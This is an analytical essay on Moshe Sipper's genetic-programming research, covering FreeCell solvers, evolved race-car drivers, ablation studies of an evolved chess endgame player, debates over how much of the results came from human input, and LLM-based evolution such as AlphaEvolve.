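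Policy-FreeCell came first by win rate in a later version of the list, with 99.65% against 99.33% for the best human. That gap is too large to be chance over so many games. The humans played different deals from Policy-FreeCell, but Elyasaf and colleagues reasonably assume that both sets were random and about equally hard. However, the human players may not all have been trying to win as often as possible. One of the three most frequent players averaged 68 seconds on a deal and won only 66% of the time.

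In the 1990s, Dave Ring organised volunteers to find out whether all of the same 32,000 deals could be solved. According to The FreeCell Project, he gave them sets of 100 and passed any deal that someone could not solve to another player. Together they solved every deal except number 11982, and Bodlaender (1996) reports that an exhaustive computer search proved that deal unsolvable. The volunteers had thus solved 524 of the 525 deals that GA-FreeCell failed to solve. They had far more time and could try again, so the comparison does not measure speed, but it shows that "breathing" methods could solve difficult deals that the evolved program could not.

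The claim about other programs depends heavily on the word "published". Elyasaf and colleagues acknowledge that many solvers were available online, but they call Heineman's the best and measure progress against it. Heineman's solver had no special academic standing that would justify ignoring the others, since he had described it in a blog column linked to a book.

Some hobby programs were much more successful. According to *Freecell and its unsolvable games*, a program that Don Woods ran in 1994 solved all but 14 of a million random deals. At that rate, we would expect it to fail on fewer than one deal in 32,000. In July 2010, a year before the GA-FreeCell paper, *Solvability Statistics of Two Freecell Games* reported that Freecell Solver had solved more than 25,000 of Microsoft's 32,000 deals with two free cells instead of four, which makes the game much harder.

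These programs may have examined more nodes or taken longer than GA-FreeCell on ordinary deals, but the group did not run them for comparison. GA-FreeCell clearly improved on Heineman's solver, but other solvers of its time solved more deals. Policy-FreeCell also solved fewer deals than the best solver of its time, leaving 111 solvable deals unsolved.

Solvers can now settle almost any ordinary FreeCell deal. Masten (2022), in *FreeCell*, reports that Theodore Pringle and Shlomi Fish ran 8,589,934,591 deals and solved all but 102,075, or about one in 84,000. Solitaire Laboratory's *FreeCell* guide mentions a complete catalogue of solutions for an extended set of a million deals. Researchers have since moved on to programs that can handle many card games, such as Solvitaire, which *The Winnability of Klondike Solitaire and Many Other Patience Games* (2026) uses to estimate how often a player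 can win a wide range of them.

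## What the evolved programs contain and who supplied the ingenuity

Match scores and node counts measure how well an evolved program works, but we have to read its code to see where the good ideas came from. Sipper's group did this in detail for two games. In car racing, they found a useful calculation that nobody had given the drivers. In chess, they analyzed one of their best endgame players to find out which building blocks mattered.

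### Race-car drivers

The Robot Auto Racing Simulator models forces such as acceleration and friction, and hobbyists used it for regular tournaments between 1995 and 2004. Each driver program outputs a desired speed and a wheel angle about 20 times per simulated second. Shichel and Sipper evolved one expression for the speed and another for the angle. Their drivers were "reactive", meaning they could respond only to the road as they reached it. Other drivers analyze the track before the race and are generally faster.

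The two best drivers came from separate runs. GP-Single-1 evolved to cover as much distance as possible in 250 simulated seconds, and GP-Single-2 to finish a lap quickly. Both trained on a single track, Sepang, a replica of the Malaysian circuit. Sipper compares them with the 12 reactive drivers that people had written for the simulator's latest release:

| Test | GP-Single-2 | GP-Single-1 | Best human-written driver |
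|---|---|---|---|
| Training track, average lap | 159.8 s | 160.9 s | 160.9 s (Vector) |
| 16 other tracks, one lap alone | 215 points | 186 points | 229 points (Vector) |
| The same 16 tracks, three laps with other cars | 242 points | 168 points | 200 points (Mafanja) |

GP-Single-2 came first on the training track. On the other 16 tracks, the evolved drivers came second and third of 14, and between them had the best result on seven tracks, compared with six for Vector.

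One lap on an empty track suited the evolved drivers, because people had written the other drivers for long races in traffic, where a car has to limit damage and manage its fuel. The evolved drivers picked up a little damage on every lap. This didn't matter over a single lap, but in races of 30 to 50 laps they always broke down before the end. GP-Single-2 won the three-lap races against other cars even though it had no information about where those cars were, and Sipper thinks it did so by barging through them.

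The choice of training track strongly affected how well the evolved drivers did on other tracks. When the researchers trained drivers on a much simpler track, v01, the best one lapped it in 34.1 seconds, beating GP-Single-2's 35.0. But on another track it averaged 90 seconds against GP-Single-2's 49, and on Sepang it broke down before completing a lap. The evolved drivers' success on new tracks therefore owes a lot to the people who picked Sepang for training because of its mix of bends, U-turns and straights.

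### "Time to crash"

The drivers' building blocks included the car's speed (V), its sideways drift (NV) and the distance it could travel in its current direction before leaving the road (AH). GP-Single-2's speed expression contains 47 functions and terminals, but whenever the car is moving and has road ahead of it, the expression simplifies to:

desired speed = AH/V + AH − 0.87 × NV²

The driver goes faster when there is more clear road and slows down when it drifts. AH/V, distance divided by speed, is how long the car has before it leaves the road if nothing changes. Sipper calls this "time to crash". With 400 feet of clear road and no drift, the formula gives 2 at 100 feet per second and 1.5 at 200, so a faster car gets a lower target.

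The steering expression also uses this ratio. Writing T for AH/V, it becomes:

wheel angle = S ÷ [2AH × (T + AH) × (2AH − NV²) × (T + T²)]

When the car has less than about 280 feet of clear road, S is the angle of the road edge; otherwise, it is a correction for drift. The divisor generally shrinks as the edge gets closer, so the driver turns more sharply. Both formulas here follow the printed code. Sipper's simplified equations reverse some signs but also contain AH/V.

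Sipper argues that time to crash is clearly important to a driver, and that evolution found a way to express it even though the researchers had not supplied it. This is the book's best example of a useful concept missing from the researchers' list.

The ratio of V and AH was easy to find by chance, though. The drivers were built from 14 terminals and nine functions. If every choice is equally likely, a random function with only terminals as inputs will divide one of V and AH by the other about once in 900 tries. The first generation had 250 drivers with two random trees each, so it probably contained the ratio. Selection then had to keep the ratio and build a good formula around it.

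AH was much harder to calculate. It required trigonometry and loops, which the researchers thought their evolving code could not produce, so they wrote the calculation themselves.

Sipper also treats the repeated use of AH/V as a sign of its value, but this is weak evidence. Whigham (2014), in *Wolfgang Banzhaf: Genetic programming and emergence*, showed that even without selection, recombination and random drift produce repeated code patterns more often than expected by chance. Altenberg (2014), in *Mathematics Awaits*, calls selection and the genetic operators "co-equal creators" of such patterns.

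Two of the four copies of V ÷ AH in GP-Single-2's speed expression do nothing. They are in a part that makes up more than half of the expression and runs only when V ÷ AH equals 0. That part then divides by 0, which gives 0 in this system, so it always returns 0. Disabling the ratio and racing the driver again would be a better test of how much the ratio matters, but Sipper reports no such experiment.

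### Taking a chess player apart

The researchers ran tests of this kind on Gpec, a chess endgame player from generation 190 that averaged 0.485 (0.5 is parity) against Crafty and Master. They wanted to know whether its skill went beyond the chess knowledge they had put in.

The analysis of Gpec began with its moves. Gpec played a queen-and-rook endgame against itself while Crafty analysed White's options, typically for 25 to 30 seconds per move. White always had at least 36 legal moves. Gpec always gave Crafty's preferred move its top score, though other moves sometimes tied. On the second move, White could have captured a rook. Gpec gave the capture a score of 4 and gave 6 to each of three checks that, according to Crafty, forced mate in 8 or 13 moves.

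That is impressive for a program that looks only one move ahead, but it is a single game, and the researchers selected it. *Analyzing the Intelligence of a Genetically Programmed Chess Player* (Hauptman and Sipper, 2005) had examined four games.

Next, they measured how much each building block contributed, in three ways:

- They used the block alone as the whole evaluation function and recorded the score.
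- They disabled it in several strong players, so that it returned zero or a random number, and recorded how far their scores fell.
- They withheld it from ten new evolutionary runs and recorded how far the best players fell short of Gpec.

Sipper averages the three figures to get a block's "strength". These are four of his results:

| What the block checks | Alone | Disabled | Withheld | Strength |
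|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's pieces are safe from capture | 0.26 | 0.131 | 0.10 | 0.164 |
| The opponent can give checkmate next move (IsMateInOne) | 0.16 | 0.105 | 0.15 | 0.138 |
| Material on the board | 0.18 | 0.056 | 0.11 | 0.115 |
| The enemy king is in check | 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.10 | 0.057 |

On its own, IsMateInOne did no better than a random evaluation function, but it was important in players that could combine it with other blocks. This is good evidence that the combinations mattered.

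The third measure is less reliable because Gpec was one of the best players from the project, and ten new runs might well have fallen short of it even with every block available. The researchers needed ten runs with the full set of blocks for comparison.

They then evolved players that could use only two blocks, trying all 21 pairs of seven strong ones. The best pair scored 0.26, no better than the first block in the table by itself. Sipper concludes that pairing strong blocks is not enough to explain Gpec's skill. But a player with two blocks can always ignore one, so a pair should do at least as well as its better member, and many pairs did worse. IsMateInOne scored 0.16 alone and 0.04 when paired with the check on the enemy king. Noise or poor searching must explain at least some of these results, so they are weak evidence about how well the blocks work together.

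The evolved players did better with more blocks. The researchers increased the number of blocks in steps of five, from 1 to all 31, and the players overtook Master at about 21. Sipper calls this a "leap", although he also says the graph looks almost linear.

The bigger problem is that the researchers built several good combinations of blocks by hand and added them to the runs when improvement became difficult. Sipper acknowledges that this sped up evolution. Because they did this, the experiment can't show that the combinations emerged from simple parts without human help.

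### What Gpec's code does

Sipper says that Gpec does not use IsMateInOne. However, the block appears eight times in the one Gpec tree he prints, which handles positions where the player is ahead in material. The tree fills most of a page, but almost all of it comes down to a short rule:

- If a move gives check and leaves the player's pieces safe, its score is the number of moves denied to the enemy king.
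- If it gives check but leaves a piece open to capture, it usually scores 0, or −1,000 if the opponent could then give checkmate.
- If it does not give check, it scores 0 or 1.

The −1,000 comes from IsMateInOne, so the block does affect play. The tree also seems to contain a mistake. Taken literally, it scores a checkmate that also creates a fork as 0, lower than an ordinary safe check. Sipper mentions that the evolved players occasionally missed mates, and this could be one reason.

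Material stayed level throughout the sample game, so Gpec presumably chose those moves with its tree for even positions. Because the book doesn't include that tree, we can't tell why Gpec rated the checks above the rook.

Sipper and two colleagues developed a test for emergence in 1999, which he restated in *Commentary on "Genetic Programming and Emergence"* (2013). The designer describes a system's parts in one language, and an observer describes its behaviour in another. For the behaviour to count as emergent, the link between the two must be unobvious enough to surprise the observer.

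Gpec does not do very well on this test. Sipper observes tactics such as giving check, cornering the king and making forks, but the designers had supplied a block for each. Its preference for a distant mate over a rook is more surprising, because no block looks that far ahead. Time to crash also does better, since nobody had put it in the drivers' vocabulary, although the link is easy to follow once we see the formula.

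### Attribute 17

Sipper openly acknowledges the human contribution and considers it a strength of GP. John Koza, who did much to establish the field, and his colleagues had listed 16 desirable attributes for a system that writes programs automatically, such as reusing code and scaling to larger problems. In 2007, Sipper and colleagues proposed a seventeenth, "Cooperative with humans", and Sipper makes it the main argument of his last chapter. He thinks expert knowledge is easier to add to GP than to methods such as neural networks, because an expert's concept can be used directly as a terminal.

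The first version of the evolved chess programs, for example, had only simple terminals and used arithmetic. After watching the programs play and consulting a chess master, the researchers removed most of the arithmetic and reworked the terminals so that higher values were always better for the player. After more advice, they added the complex terminals and split each program into three trees. Sipper and colleagues say that the terminals contain "the bulk of the imbued human intelligence".

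Koza wanted a high ratio of machine output to human input, or A/I, where A is what the automated method delivers and I is the intelligence that people supply. Sipper objects that the ratio can be very high when I is close to zero, even if the machine achieves little. He proposes a different goal:

A − I ≥ Mε

Mε stands for a "meaningful epsilon", an improvement that may be small but matters. A slightly better chess player could become world champion, for example. On this view, researchers should put in as much knowledge as they can and ask whether the machine adds anything worthwhile.

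Sipper's goal is better for building a strong player, while Koza's is better for finding out how much a machine can do alone. Neither formula is a real measurement, because A and I have no units. Sipper's version does suggest a practical test of whether people or evolution can better combine the same building blocks.

The evolved programs seem to do well on that test. Specialised chess players beat Master, and the evolved Rush Hour policies searched far fewer nodes than the researchers' own policy, with the same blocks available in both cases. Experts often know which features of a position matter but can't say exactly how to weigh them against each other, and GP seems to have helped most with this weighing.

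The researchers compared evolution with their own first attempts at handmade players, and there is no sign that they put similar effort into those. They kept revising the evolutionary system until they were satisfied with it. Sipper writes that none of the book's results came from the first setup, "Nor the second or third, for that matter". The racing project stalled for months until the team found a bug in its own changes to the simulator. A fairer comparison would give a programmer the same amount of time to improve a handmade player. Running a simpler automatic method, such as random search, on the same building blocks would also help separate the benefit of evolution from the benefit of trying a huge number of combinations.

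Sipper's group has also tried supplying less knowledge. Benbassat, Elyasaf and Sipper (2012), in *More or Less?*, contrast a "minimalist" approach to board games with the "maximalist" one they used for FreeCell. For Reversi, the minimalist players had only basic facts about the board, plus the number of corners each side held. They looked four plies ahead and beat handmade opponents that looked five and seven plies ahead. Those opponents were fairly weak, because they judged positions by counting pieces, which is a poor guide in Reversi until late in the game.

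Even the Reversi programs drew on human advice. Experienced players know that corners are valuable because the opponent can never recapture them. At a late stage, the researchers also added a terminal for the number of available moves, which they report "greatly increased the playing ability" of the better programs.

Reviewers valued the book mostly as a guide. Gosling (2012), in *Moshe Sipper: Evolved to Win*, recommended it to anyone interested in evolutionary computation and games. Gustafson (2012), in a review also titled *Evolved to Win*, called it "a key milestone" for the GP community and expected it to help students for years, but pointed readers to the original papers for more rigorous descriptions and results. Koza also praised it, despite the disagreement over A/I. Lee Spector, in an endorsement on Sipper's web page for the book, describes it as advice on using evolution "in conjunction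 with human expertise", which is close to Attribute 17.

### Evolution with language models

In 2010, Sipper and Michael Orlov predicted that programming by evolution would be common in about fifty years. Sipper quotes this on his page *Darwinian Software Engineering*. Part of the prediction came true much sooner, through a method the book does not cover.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person gives it a starting program and code that scores candidates. Language models generate edits based on earlier programs and their scores. The system runs the edited programs and keeps promising ones for later rounds. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method used since 1969 needed 49.

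This is still a cycle of variation and selection, but the variation is very different. Subtree crossover is random, apart from any type checks. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human code and writing, so it can suggest a known algorithm or rewrite many lines together. It does not need a hand-picked list of terminals and functions. The racing team had to supply the AH block, with its loops and trigonometry, but a language model could write a block like it. Each suggestion takes far more computing than a crossover, but a much larger share of the suggestions make sense.

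Sipper is also interested in learned variation. Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Moshe Sipper* lists a 2024 chapter by Sipper on using deep learning for the operators of evolutionary algorithms.

Language models make it harder to say who supplied the ingenuity. AlphaEvolve's users may contribute very little compared with what they get back, so it does well by Koza's ratio. But the model also draws on a vast amount of human knowledge from its training, and it is unclear how much of that should count as I, the intelligence people supply. In Sipper's chess work, we can at least read the list of terminals to see what people put in.

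AlphaEvolve's developers did test some of its parts separately. Results on their test problems got worse when they removed the evolutionary loop and when they used only a smaller language model, so the loop and the larger model both contributed. People still had to write the scoring code, and a poor choice there can do as much harm as training a race-car driver on the v01 track.
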